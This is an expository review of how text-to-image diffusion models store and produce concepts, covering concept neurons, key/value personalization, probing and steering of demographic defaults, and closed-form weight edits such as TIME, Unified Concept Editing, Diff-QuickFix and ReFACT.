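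In *Cones*, switching off the concept neurons made the outline of the user's cat appear in the attention map of the rare token, and the cat itself appear in the picture. In *ConceptPrune*, by contrast, switching off the selected weights removed Van Gogh's style. The two methods use "neuron" for weights with opposite effects, because the *Cones* search selects weights that interfere with drawing the cat.

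The search for these neurons is itself a form of training, so they shouldn't be read as the place where the model had already stored the cat. Gradient descent adjusts a scaling factor for every weight to lower the loss on the photographs, and each factor then becomes either 0 or 1. This teaches the model about as well as the alternatives do. For single subjects, the CLIP similarity to the photographs was 0.725 for *Cones*, 0.722 for Custom Diffusion and 0.731 for DreamBooth, and *Cones* followed the prompt slightly better than either.

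The search also can't show that attention layers are special, because Liu and colleagues, citing Custom Diffusion, looked only at key and value weights in those layers. They did include self-attention as well as cross-attention. The layer they use to illustrate the neurons has "attn1" in its name, which denotes self-attention in Hugging Face's code, so some of the subject was stored in layers that Custom Diffusion leaves alone.

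In that layer, the neurons for a cat and a wooden pot overlapped by 2.4%, and setting both groups to zero let the model draw both subjects in one picture. If each group contains the average 1.3% of the layer's weights, the cat and the pot share more weights than chance would produce, since two random groups of that size would overlap by about 0.7%. Liu and colleagues nonetheless take the small overlap as a sign that the neurons are well separated.

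### Keys for where, values for what

Custom Diffusion trains keys and values in the same way. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (Tewel, Gal and colleagues, 2023) argues that they have different roles, with keys controlling where the subject goes and values controlling what it looks like. The paper reports that Textual Inversion's new word for a dog could draw attention across the whole image, leaving the rest of the prompt with little influence. Its method, Perfusion, keeps the keys of the ordinary class word, "dog", and learns only the values.

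For a teddy bear called Hugsy, the method estimates a typical text vector $i_*$ for the name and changes what each cross-attention matrix $W$ does with a text vector $e$:

$$h = W e^{\perp} + o_*\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(e) - \beta}{\tau}\right)$$

The first term applies the old matrix to $e^{\perp}$, the part of the vector unrelated to Hugsy. The second adds a fixed output $o_*$, scaled by how closely the vector resembles Hugsy's. The similarity $s(e)$ is 1 for an exact match, and the sigmoid $\sigma$, with threshold $\beta$ and sharpness set by $\tau$, suppresses $o_*$ for words that are only loosely related. In the key matrices, $o_*$ is the key for an ordinary teddy, while in the value matrices it is learned. Training therefore learns one value vector per layer, or 12,480 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 going by the layer widths, plus the vector for the name.

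In a study with 11 subjects, raters ranked Perfusion's pictures slightly above Custom Diffusion's and well above DreamBooth's, with average scores of 2.18, 2.06 and 1.75 out of 3. When Tewel and colleagues trained the keys as well, the pictures matched the poses in the photographs more closely but followed the prompt less well. With the keys locked, a particular cat toy looked more and more like a generic toy as training went on, perhaps because the values had to adapt to keys meant for the whole class.

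The result fits Yi and colleagues' end-token swaps, in which changing the values altered the picture but changing the keys barely did. It suggests that most of what distinguishes Hugsy from other teddies can enter through the values. But training produced those values from Hugsy's photographs, so the experiment shows that the values are a good place to add a new subject and gives little evidence about how the model represents the teddies it already knew.

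*AlignIT* (2024) restricts the change further, to the keys and values at the new subject's own position in the prompt. It does this because personalization methods also disturb the keys and values of other words, which makes the model follow the prompt less closely. The method takes the subject's keys and values from a short dummy prompt and leaves those of every other word as they were in the unmodified model. Tewel and colleagues considered a simple replacement of this kind but rejected it because the text encoder has already spread the subject's information to other positions by then.

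### From "easy to write to" to "stored"

The argument that leads from these methods to a claim about storage has three steps:

1. When researchers fine-tune the whole U-Net on a new subject, the cross-attention weights change the most.
2. Training only the key and value matrices is enough to teach the subject.
3. So the model stores its subjects in those matrices.

Kumari and colleagues wanted an efficient way to train, and infer only that cross-attention plays a significant role during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues cite them as showing that key and value layers dominate the generation of subjects, and then study those layers to learn how a diffusion model memorizes subjects.

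The first step of the argument is shaky because of how the measure treats small weights, while the second is well supported. Even if both are true, the conclusion also requires that a model keep the subjects from its original training in the place where a few hundred more training steps can most easily add a new one. None of these experiments tests that premise, and there is reason to doubt it. Original training adjusted every weight of the U-Net over a vast number of pictures, whereas fine-tuning has a handful of photographs and a word whose meaning it must change. The quickest way to reduce the loss may be to change which visual features the word calls up, while the features themselves, such as fur, floppy ears and a wet nose, could stay in layers that hardly change.

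The second step also proves too much, because very different changes are enough:

| Method | What changes | Numbers changed in Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | 768 |
| Perfusion | One value vector per cross-attention layer, one word vector | About 13,000 |
| Custom Diffusion | Key and value matrices, one word vector | About 19 million |
| DreamBooth | The whole U-Net | About 860 million |

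By the reasoning of the third step, the first row would show that the model stores dogs in its text encoder's vocabulary. The same reasoning would give other locations for *P+*, which learns a separate word vector for each cross-attention layer, and B-LoRA, which trains two stacks of SDXL. Training can add a dog in any of these places, but at most one of them could be the only place where the model stores dogs.

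Textual Inversion freezes every weight and learns only a new vector, so whatever the model draws must come from abilities the weights already had. The vector's 768 numbers mainly select a combination of features that the rest of the network can already draw, rather than describe the subject. If learning a new subject is mostly this kind of selection, methods that train the keys and values may also mainly change which existing features are selected.

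DreamBooth's better likenesses suggest that the frozen model can't already draw everything about a particular dog, since training the weights would then gain nothing. The size of the gain depends on the test. Kumari and colleagues report that Textual Inversion's pictures score as the most similar to the photographs, and that raters were almost evenly split between it and Custom Diffusion on likeness. Ruiz and colleagues' raters clearly favoured DreamBooth. Ruiz and colleagues argue that CLIP overlooks the differences between two members of a class, which would explain why the CLIP scores don't favour DreamBooth. Most likely, the existing weights supply most of the dog and training adds the details that distinguish it from other dogs. The question of where training stores those details therefore concerns a small part of what the model needs to draw the animal.

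### An experiment that would separate them

A researcher could compare where ordinary training stores a subject with where fine-tuning most easily writes it by teaching a model the same subject both ways. The researcher would make two copies of a small, partly trained model and continue ordinary training on both with the same pictures in the same order, except that only the first copy would see Snoopy. Because the copies share a starting point, their weights should stay compatible enough to exchange. The researcher would then move one group of weights at a time from the first copy to the second: the cross-attention keys and values, self-attention layers, residual layers, and feedforward layers. If moving a group lets the second copy draw Snoopy, that group holds something that ordinary training learned about him. Finally, the researcher would fine-tune all the weights of a fresh second copy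 on five pictures of Snoopy and repeat the transfers from that model.

If the keys and values hold Snoopy after fine-tuning but not after ordinary training, they are easy to write to but are not where the model usually stores subjects. If they hold him in both cases, fine-tuning and ordinary training store the subject in the same place, at least for subjects like Snoopy. If no single group of weights holds him, the researcher would have to move several groups together, since each may hold part of him.

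An easier experiment would test the locating methods on existing models by teaching the same new dog to three copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, training only the cross-attention keys and values in the first, only self-attention in the second and only the residual layers in the third. If the second and third copies failed to learn the dog, that would be the first direct evidence that keys and values are special places to write new subjects. If they succeeded, the experimenter would know which layers hold the dog in each copy and could check whether a locating method finds them. LocoGen compares only cross-attention layers, so it would point to them in all three copies, even though they are unchanged in two. Causal tracing can test every layer. If it also gave the same answer for all three copies, its causal states could not be where the models store the dog.

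## Attributes the prompt leaves open, and the role of self-attention

Every concept so far had a word in the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", "Snoopy" or a made-up name for a new dog. "A photo of a person" has no word for gender, age or skin colour, but the picture still has to show them. Models don't fill in these attributes evenly. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures from four such prompts with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% showed white people, but Gemini drew mostly women and GPT Image mostly men, so the words alone don't determine the default.

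*DIMCIM* (2025), a benchmark of default and requested attributes, found that models easily draw some uncommon attributes on request but fail to produce them unprompted. In a model trained on 12 million captioned images, how often an attribute appeared when the prompt didn't mention it closely followed how often it appeared in the training pictures.

Prompt substitution is hard to use here because it needs a word such as "woman" to substitute, and once that word is added, the prompt no longer leaves open the attribute that the experiment is meant to study.

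### What the noise decides and what the model decides

If a prompt that leaves gender open produces 90 men and 10 women in 100 runs with a deterministic sampler, only the starting noise can explain which runs produced the women. Ban, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, found patches of starting noise that tend to produce an object wherever they are placed, even when copied into another noise sample and used with other prompts. *Latent Directions* (2024) changed which people Stable Diffusion draws for a neutral prompt by adding a learned direction to the starting noise.

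But the noise comes from the same distribution for every prompt, so it can't explain why there were 90 men instead of 50. The trained weights and the prompt set those odds, which can be hard to overcome. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) searched for starting noise that would make "photo of a doctor" show a chosen demographic group, and the search often failed. It worked better when the researchers first optimised the noise with the group named in the prompt and then switched to the neutral wording, but it still sometimes failed, particularly for underrepresented combinations of group and occupation.

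### Probing for the choice

In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues looked for the layers where the choice becomes visible inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. They proceeded as follows:

1. Generate about 3,000 pictures from open prompts, such as "a headshot of a person". Save each layer's activations at every denoising step, averaged over the image positions.
2. Label each finished picture, for example as a man or a woman, with a separate classifier based on CLIP.
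3. For each layer and step, train a linear probe to predict the label from the saved activations.
4. Rank the layers by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best two to four.

The probe is a logistic regression, so it predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. Its weight vector $w$ points in the direction that best separates the two classes. Zaleska and colleagues used this direction to steer new pictures, by adding a multiple of it to the activations $H$ at the chosen layers:

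$$H' = H + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the picture towards one class and a negative $\alpha$ towards the other. Steering started at step 15, because the probes were much less accurate before then.

Probes that read activations after a self-attention layer were generally more accurate than probes that read them after a cross-attention layer. Both did best around the middle of the U-Net. The layers chosen for gender were the four self-attention layers in the middle block and the second up block. In the U-Net, a cross-attention layer directly follows each self-attention layer, and the ones that follow these four are cross-attention layers 7 to 10, which include LocoGen's window for style. Probing and prompt substitution thus identify much the same part of the network, but different layers within it.

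### Steering self-attention and cross-attention

To even out the results, the researchers picked a direction at random for each batch of pictures and steered the whole batch that way. They then measured the fairness discrepancy, the distance between the desired shares of each group, $\bar p$, and the shares $p$ among the generated pictures:

$$\text{FD} = \|\bar p - p\|_2$$

For two genders and an even target, a score of 0.564 means a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 means about 56 to 44. Choosing the steering direction at random already balances the targets, so the score mostly measures how reliably the steering works.

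| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering after self-attention worked better for all three attributes, and by a wide margin for gender. A difference in steering strength doesn't seem to explain this. In the gender test, steering cross-attention changed the pictures about as much as steering self-attention did (similarity to the originals was 0.863 and 0.856, respectively), but it changed the gender less often. For race, steering self-attention lowered image quality, with an FID of 129.5 against 120.3.

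Other methods balance some attributes better. In the comparison by Zaleska and colleagues, *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which adjusts sparse-autoencoder features in the middle block, scored 0.046 for gender and 0.049 for age, against 0.087 and 0.133 in the main results for their own method. Their method did better on race (0.266 against 0.401), and they argue that it offers the best balance between fairness, image quality and fidelity to the prompt.

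### What a probe can show and what steering adds

An accurate probe shows only that a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict gender, not that the layer produced this information or that later layers use it. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise and the prompt already determine the outcome, so the information exists before any layer runs, and the probe measures how easy it is to read at that layer.

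A failed probe shows even less, because low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe can't extract it. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) make this point about their own method in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They train a language model to answer questions about a picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It answered questions about prompted details roughly equally well at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, but its answers about unprompted details tended to improve over those steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while clothing, hair and colour became much more readable later. At all three steps, the language model did better than a vision model that looked at the picture decoded at that step.

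Self-attention's advantage may also come partly from what the layers compute. The layer names in the paper suggest that the probes read each layer's own update. If so, a cross-attention probe reads a mixture of value vectors that are the same in every run of a given prompt, and only the mixing weights can distinguish a man from a woman. A self-attention layer mixes features of the image, which differ from run to run. A probe also can't detect a shift towards men that cross-attention gives equally to every picture, because the probe learns only from differences between pictures.

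Steering along the direction the probe found changes the person in the finished picture, which is further evidence that later layers respond to that direction. It doesn't establish that the model normally chooses the gender at the steered layer, because a strong enough shift could change the gender even at a layer that only passes the information on. The same problem arises in causal tracing. To test whether the direction is necessary, one could remove the component of the activations along $w$ and check whether the pictures still show the same genders.

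Zaleska and colleagues suggest that self-attention takes independent cues from the noise, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and combines them into one consistent person. This is plausible, since self-attention is the part of the U-Net that directly connects distant positions, but their experiments don't test it. Probing single positions before and after each self-attention layer would show whether their cues become more consistent. They also trained probes on ten random positions per picture instead of the average over all of them, and gender steering was only slightly worse (0.136 against 0.094), so single positions carry much of the information.

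The published comparison also covers only attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components, including feedforward layers, and found that the first block's feedforward layer ranked high for every attribute they tested. Swapping the outputs of the four highest-scoring components between two images transferred the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 8% for four random components. But the prompts specified those attributes, so the result doesn't show which components determine attributes the prompt leaves open.

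### How neutral a neutral prompt is

When a prompt doesn't mention an attribute, its words are neutral about that attribute but its text vectors are not, although Zaleska and colleagues argue that cross-attention is "agnostic" in this case. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) replaced "person" in captions with "man" or "woman". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text vectors of the neutral captions were closer to the masculine versions (similarity 0.931) than to the feminine ones (0.909), and so were the final latents (0.798 against 0.770).

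In version 2.0, the gap in the text vectors almost disappeared (0.982 against 0.980), while the gap in the latents stayed about as large (0.790 against 0.767). This suggests that most of version 2.0's skew arises in the U-Net, although similarities from different text encoders aren't strictly comparable.

Changing the text vectors alone can also reverse a default. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) added a gender direction to the text vectors of "carpenter" and "nurse". The carpenter became a woman at a strength of about 0.75, and the nurse became a man at about 1.5. The occupation word therefore influences the gender shown, and in a U-Net it can do so only through cross-attention.

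In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text vectors also drift during generation in Stable Diffusion 3, where the image can change them. They ran the model with a neutral occupation prompt, one that named the stereotypical attribute and one that named the opposite attribute. Early in generation, the neutral prompt's text vectors moved towards those of the stereotypical prompt. The researchers attribute this to a feedback loop between the text vectors and the emerging image.

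### Whether prompted and open choices are alike

Zaleska and colleagues also tested whether naming an attribute in the prompt changes how the model produces it. They trained probes to distinguish pictures that happened to show a man from pictures generated with "a photo of a man", and did the same for seven other attributes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attribute named in the prompt | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
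|---|---|---|
| Man | 70% | 62% |
| Woman | 73% | 71% |
| Older | 84% | 69% |
| Younger | 83% | 89% |
| Dark hair | 93% | 89% |
| Light hair | 89% | 80% |
| Happy | 80% | 79% |
| Sad | 74% | 57% |

The researchers conclude that different mechanisms produce default and prompted choices, but their weakest results don't support this. At 57%, the probe could hardly distinguish a sad person the prompt asked for from one the model drew by chance, and its result for men, 62%, wasn't much better.

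High accuracy isn't conclusive either. An extra word changes the text vectors and therefore the activations, even if the same layers determine the person's age in both cases. The pictures may also differ, since a "younger person" might come out as a child, while the young people in the open set are mostly teenagers. Comparing pictures matched for apparent age would rule out this second explanation.

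The steering results suggest that the two kinds of choice have a lot in common. Gender steering gave a fairness discrepancy of 0.089 with probes trained on open prompts and 0.087 with probes trained on prompts that named the gender. The figures for the prompted version match the method's main gender result exactly, so that result apparently used probes trained on prompted pictures. Steering with the open-prompt probes changed the pictures less, however (a similarity to the originals of 0.883 against 0.850). The model produced so few old people unprompted that the researchers added prompts such as "a person with gray hair".

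Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether layers found by inserting an attribute into the prompt are also useful when the prompt leaves that attribute open. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, copied one layer's image features from one run to the other during the early steps, and measured how close the resulting picture came to that of the run that supplied the features. In Stable Diffusion 3, this test identified six layers. They then learned steering vectors for those layers and applied them to open prompts such as "a photo of a face of a" followed by an occupation. The unedited model scored 0.113 on their gender measure, where 1 means an even split. Steering the six layers raised the score to 0.597, compared with 0.430 for random layers and 0.303 for the bottom layers. The layers found with inserted attributes were therefore useful for open prompts, but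 steering random layers achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

### The US president in SDXL

"A photo of the USA president" leaves open which president to draw, and SDXL usually shows Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to recognise Obama, chose the 20 best of the 70 self-attention layers and steered 100 pictures towards him:

| Layers steered | Pictures that showed Obama | Similarity to the original pictures |
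|---|---|---|
| 20 best | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the best layers worked much better than steering random ones, and steering all 70 succeeded slightly more often but damaged the pictures. Contrary to the paper's caption, the random layers, not the best ones, kept the pictures most similar to the originals, partly because a picture that still shows Trump has changed less.

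The gap between the best and the random layers probably understates how much the choice of layers matters, because about six of 20 randomly chosen layers would be among the best 20. But SDXL already draws Obama some of the time, and without the share of unsteered pictures that show him, it isn't clear how much of the 51% came from steering the random layers.

LocoGen changed the president in SDXL by substituting a name in only three to five adjacent cross-attention layers. Steering in twenty layers involves a much larger share of the network, but the two counts aren't directly comparable, because substitution replaces everything the chosen layers read from the prompt, whereas steering makes a small change to what is already there.

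### Fine-tuning

The advantage of self-attention was much less clear when the researchers changed weights instead of activations. They generated pictures with a specific prompt, such as "a face of a young doctor", and captioned them with the open version, "a face of a doctor". They then trained low-rank updates to the selected layers. In the table of discrepancies above, updating self-attention worked better for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse for race (0.524 against 0.449). For age, it left the model slightly more skewed than before (0.770 against 0.752).

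The training task may explain this. It teaches the model to generate a young doctor for the word "doctor". That changes the word's meaning, and words enter the model through cross-attention, whereas steering doesn't involve the words.

The paper's main fine-tuning results are also identical to those in its cross-attention row, but according to the appendix, fine-tuning for gender and age used the same self-attention layers as steering. One of the two descriptions must be wrong, and if the rows are mislabelled, the comparison between the two kinds of layer would be reversed.

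Zaleska and colleagues also used prompt substitution, one layer at a time, to choose which cross-attention layers to fine-tune. Fine-tuning the layers with the strongest effect gave a gender discrepancy of 0.515, compared with 0.542 for random cross-attention layers and 0.564 for the unedited model. The differences for age and race were similarly small.

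## Editing a located layer with a closed-form weight update

Fine-tuning changes a model through hundreds or thousands of small gradient steps. If the aim is only to make the model treat one phrase as another, such as "Van Gogh" as "a painting", one can instead choose a weight matrix that processes the phrase and calculate its new values directly. Since 2023, several groups have published closed-form edits of this kind, which use nearly the same formula but apply it to different parts of the model.

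### The shared formula

A matrix with weights $W'$ turns an input vector $k$ into an output $W'k$. The papers call $k$ a key and the output a value, although $k$ need not be an attention key. The editor wants $k$ to produce a new output $v$. Usually $v$ is the original matrix's output for a different phrase, so the edit needs two pieces of text and no pictures.

Many matrices would turn $k$ into $v$. To find one that stays close to the old weights, the editor minimises

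$$\sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

The sum penalises outputs that miss their targets. The last term adds up the squares of all the weight changes, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top + \lambda\,(W - W') = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ and solving gives

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

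The second bracket always has an inverse when $\lambda$ is positive, so there is exactly one solution.

With a single edit, the formula also gives the new output for any other input $x$:

$$W x = W' x + \frac{k\cdot x}{\lambda + k\cdot k}\,\big(v - W'k\big)$$

The output for every input therefore moves in the same direction, from the old output for $k$ towards the new one. How far it moves depends on the input's overlap with $k$.

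### A two-dimensional example

Let $W'$ be the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. The edit should send $k = (1,0)$ to $v = (0,1)$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited input now goes to (0.09, 0.91), slightly short of the target because $\lambda$ keeps the weights near their original values. The input (0, 1) has no overlap with $k$ and does not move. But the input (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with $k$ and was unchanged before the edit, now goes to (0.05, 1.35). If $k$ stands for Van Gogh and (0.6, 0.8) for Monet, the edit has unintentionally damaged Monet.

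Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this problem. In the formula for a single edit, a larger $\lambda$ shrinks every shift by the same factor, so it reduces the damage to Monet only by weakening the edit equally.

### Five places to apply it

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) introduced TIME in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, applying the formula to the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edited the same matrices but added a list of concepts to protect. Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, changed a feedforward matrix in the text encoder instead. Two other teams searched for locations before editing. Basu, Zhao and colleagues designed Diff-QuickFix for the text-encoder layer they had found by causal tracing, and Basu,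 Rezaei and colleagues designed LocoEdit for the controlling layers they had found by prompt substitution.

| Method | Matrices changed | Weights in them (Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5) | Tokens used to compute the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Keys and values, all 16 cross-attention layers | 19 million | Every token of the edited prompt |
| Unified Concept Editing | Keys and values, all 16 cross-attention layers | 19 million | Last token of the concept's name |
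| LocoEdit | Keys and values, two cross-attention layers | 4 million | Last subject token |
| ReFACT | One feedforward matrix in the text encoder | 2.4 million | Last subject token |
| Diff-QuickFix | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | 0.6 million | Last subject token |

The widths of the layers determine the weight counts. The model applies the new matrix to every token of every prompt, no matter which tokens an editor used to compute it.

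### Editing every cross-attention layer

TIME takes a source prompt that leaves a detail unspecified, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that specifies it, such as "a pack of blue roses". It pairs each source token with the same token in the destination. The vector for "roses" in the source becomes $k$, and the original output for "roses" in the destination becomes $v$. The method drops "blue" because it has no matching source token, but CLIP has already encoded its meaning in the destination vector for "roses". The calculation takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

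Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits one at a time. They kept only edits whose destination prompt the unedited model could already draw, because the method redirects a phrase to existing abilities and can't teach new ones. They used CLIP to classify each picture as matching the old or the new description. After an edit, 88% of pictures for the edited prompt showed the change, as did 69% for related prompts (a puppy after an edit to "dog", for example). But the edits reduced specificity, since the share of correct pictures for neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", fell from 90% to 68%.

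This is the overlap problem from the worked example at full scale. It did not show up in measures of general quality. On everyday captions, FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell from 31.24 to 30.88.

With 82 edits at once, specificity fell to 47%, although the edits still worked on 89% of pictures. This test used a $\lambda$ of 1,000 instead of 0.1. In tuning experiments on eight edits, values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100 gave nearly the same generalization to related prompts (63–68%), probably because $\lambda$ matters only when it is comparable to $k\cdot k$, which is large for these text vectors. Raising $\lambda$ to 100,000 improved specificity from 65% to 75% but halved generalization, from 68% to 33%. Changing only the value matrices gave 60% generalization and 69% specificity, compared with 68% and 65% for changing both keys and values. Most of the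 effect therefore comes through the values, as in the end-token swaps and in Perfusion.

The overlap is clearest for professions. When Orgad and colleagues edited "a developer" towards "a female developer" to balance the genders, the pictures for "CEO" also showed more women. They had to tune $\lambda$ separately for each of 35 professions, with values from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. Some edits overshot, such as the one for teachers, which cut the share of women from 85% to 35%. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (a single gender), the average imbalance fell from 0.57 to 0.28 with separate edits, but only to 0.48 when one edit covered all the professions.

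### Protecting chosen concepts

Unified Concept Editing replaces the general penalty on weight changes with a list $P$ of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. With $E$ for the concepts to edit, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i\in E} \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\in P} \|W k_j - W'k_j\|^2$$

and the solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i\in E} v_i k_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} W'k_j k_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E} k_i k_i^\top + \sum_{j\in P} k_j k_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

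A protected concept is an edit whose target is its old output. TIME is the special case in which the protected concepts are the coordinate axes of the input space, so it protects every direction equally. In practice, some of this equal protection has to remain in the formula, because the matrix on the right can't be inverted unless the listed vectors span all 768 dimensions of the text vectors.

Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the protected list in the two-dimensional example, and keeping $\lambda = 0.1$, gives the last column here:

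| Input | Before the edit | After the edit | After the edit, with (0.6, 0.8) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited input | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.13, 0.87) |
| (0.6, 0.8), the overlapping input | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) | (0.53, 0.87) |
| (0, 1), the orthogonal input | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The output for the protected input now barely changes, but the output for the orthogonal input, which the plain edit left alone, is badly wrong. Two dimensions are too few to edit one concept, protect another and leave everything else unchanged. The real text vectors have 768 dimensions, which allows far more but is still a limit.

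Gandikota and colleagues ran into a limit when they erased artists from Stable Diffusion. They mapped each artist's name to a generic word such as "art" and protected the rest of a list of 1,000 artists. The scores are for everyday captions, and the last column (LPIPS) measures how much an image differs visually from the one the unedited model generates with the same noise.

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | Change in the picture |
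|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With up to about 100 artists erased, general quality holds, though individual pictures change noticeably. At 500, the model is close to useless. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate pictures in general. The formula itself may be a simpler explanation. An edit that sends 500 different vectors to the same output flattens up to 500 of the 768 dimensions, which ordinary words also partly use. The true number is smaller because the artists' names overlap, but the protected list contained only artists, not ordinary concepts such as dogs or kitchens. Repeating the test with everyday captions on the protected list would show which explanation is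 right.

Objects gave much better results without any protected list. The researchers erased ten classes one at a time, including parachutes, gas pumps and a dog breed. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, while accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. The overlap formula predicts this for objects as different as a parachute and a gas pump, so the result is weak evidence of how erasing an object affects closely related ones.

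For professions, the method chooses a target that mixes the profession with attributes:

$$v = W'\big(k + \alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_p a_p\big)$$

Here the $a$ vectors come from words such as "male" and "female". A loop generates test pictures, measures the proportions, adjusts the $\alpha$ values and recomputes the edit. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the goal, the loop moves it to the protected list so that later edits don't disturb it. Averaged over 35 professions, the distance from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME and 0.31 for TIME with the protection term. The gain thus comes partly from protection and partly from checking the pictures, though the checking makes the method slower than a closed-form edit alone.

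### Editing the text encoder

A change to the text encoder affects all the U-Net's cross-attention layers, because they all take the text vectors as input. Diff-QuickFix changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer, which combines the results of the attention heads. The input $k$ is the vector at the last subject token after attention, and $v$ is what the original matrix outputs for the replacement phrase. In this early layer, the vector at "Gogh" has received information from the preceding words only once, so it should be similar in most prompts. This may be why a few pairs of phrases are enough.

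The edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods that Basu, Zhao and colleagues compared it with. It lowered the CLIP score for the removed concept about as much as those methods did. They also updated facts about five offices, including the US presidency, the British monarchy and the captaincy of England's cricket team. The CLIP score between the pictures and the outdated fact (Donald Trump as president, in the paper's example) fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score with the fact that was correct at the time (Joe Biden) rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

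Basu and colleagues also removed ten concepts at once (five artists and five objects or characters, such as Snoopy and R2D2), and the scores were similar to those of single edits. Removing fifty artists at once lowered the average score with the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

To check for damage, they removed one of the ten concepts and prompted the model for the other nine, for example asking a model without Van Gogh for a Monet. The CLIP scores hardly changed. This is a better test than everyday captions, but only one or two of the nine closely resemble any removed concept, and the average could hide a loss in those.

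The edits depend on wording in ways that are hard to predict. Most paraphrases and misspellings of Van Gogh, such as "van gog" and "Dutch artist with one ear", no longer produced his style, but "Starry night painting" did. Neither "Starry night painting" nor "Dutch artist with one ear" shares a token with his name, so token overlap can't fully explain the difference. After an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. The edit had changed what the tower's name produced, but not the model's association between "Paris" and the tower.

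ReFACT edits the second matrix of a feedforward layer in the same encoder. It uses a variant of the formula that Meng's team had developed for language models:

$$W = W' + \frac{(v - W'k)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the inputs the layer typically receives. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, so typical text serves as the protected list that would otherwise be written by hand. The layer maps the edited input exactly to its target.

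The larger difference is how Arad and colleagues choose $v$. They search for it with gradient steps rather than copying the output for another phrase. The steps move the encoder's end-of-sequence vector for "The Prince of Wales" close to its vector for "Prince William" and away from those for "Prince Charles" and unrelated captions. Only the last step, writing $v$ into the matrix, is closed-form.

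They compared the method with TIME on TIME's test set and on RoAD, a new set of 100 edits about roles and appearances. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures.

| Test set | Model | Edited prompt | Related prompts | Neighbouring prompts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's own | Unedited | 4 | 6 | 96 |
| | TIME | 83 | 64 | 76 |
| | ReFACT | 98 | 88 | 79 |
| RoAD | Unedited | 1 | 4 | 99 |
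| | TIME | 52 | 43 | 75 |
| | ReFACT | 93 | 87 | 95 |

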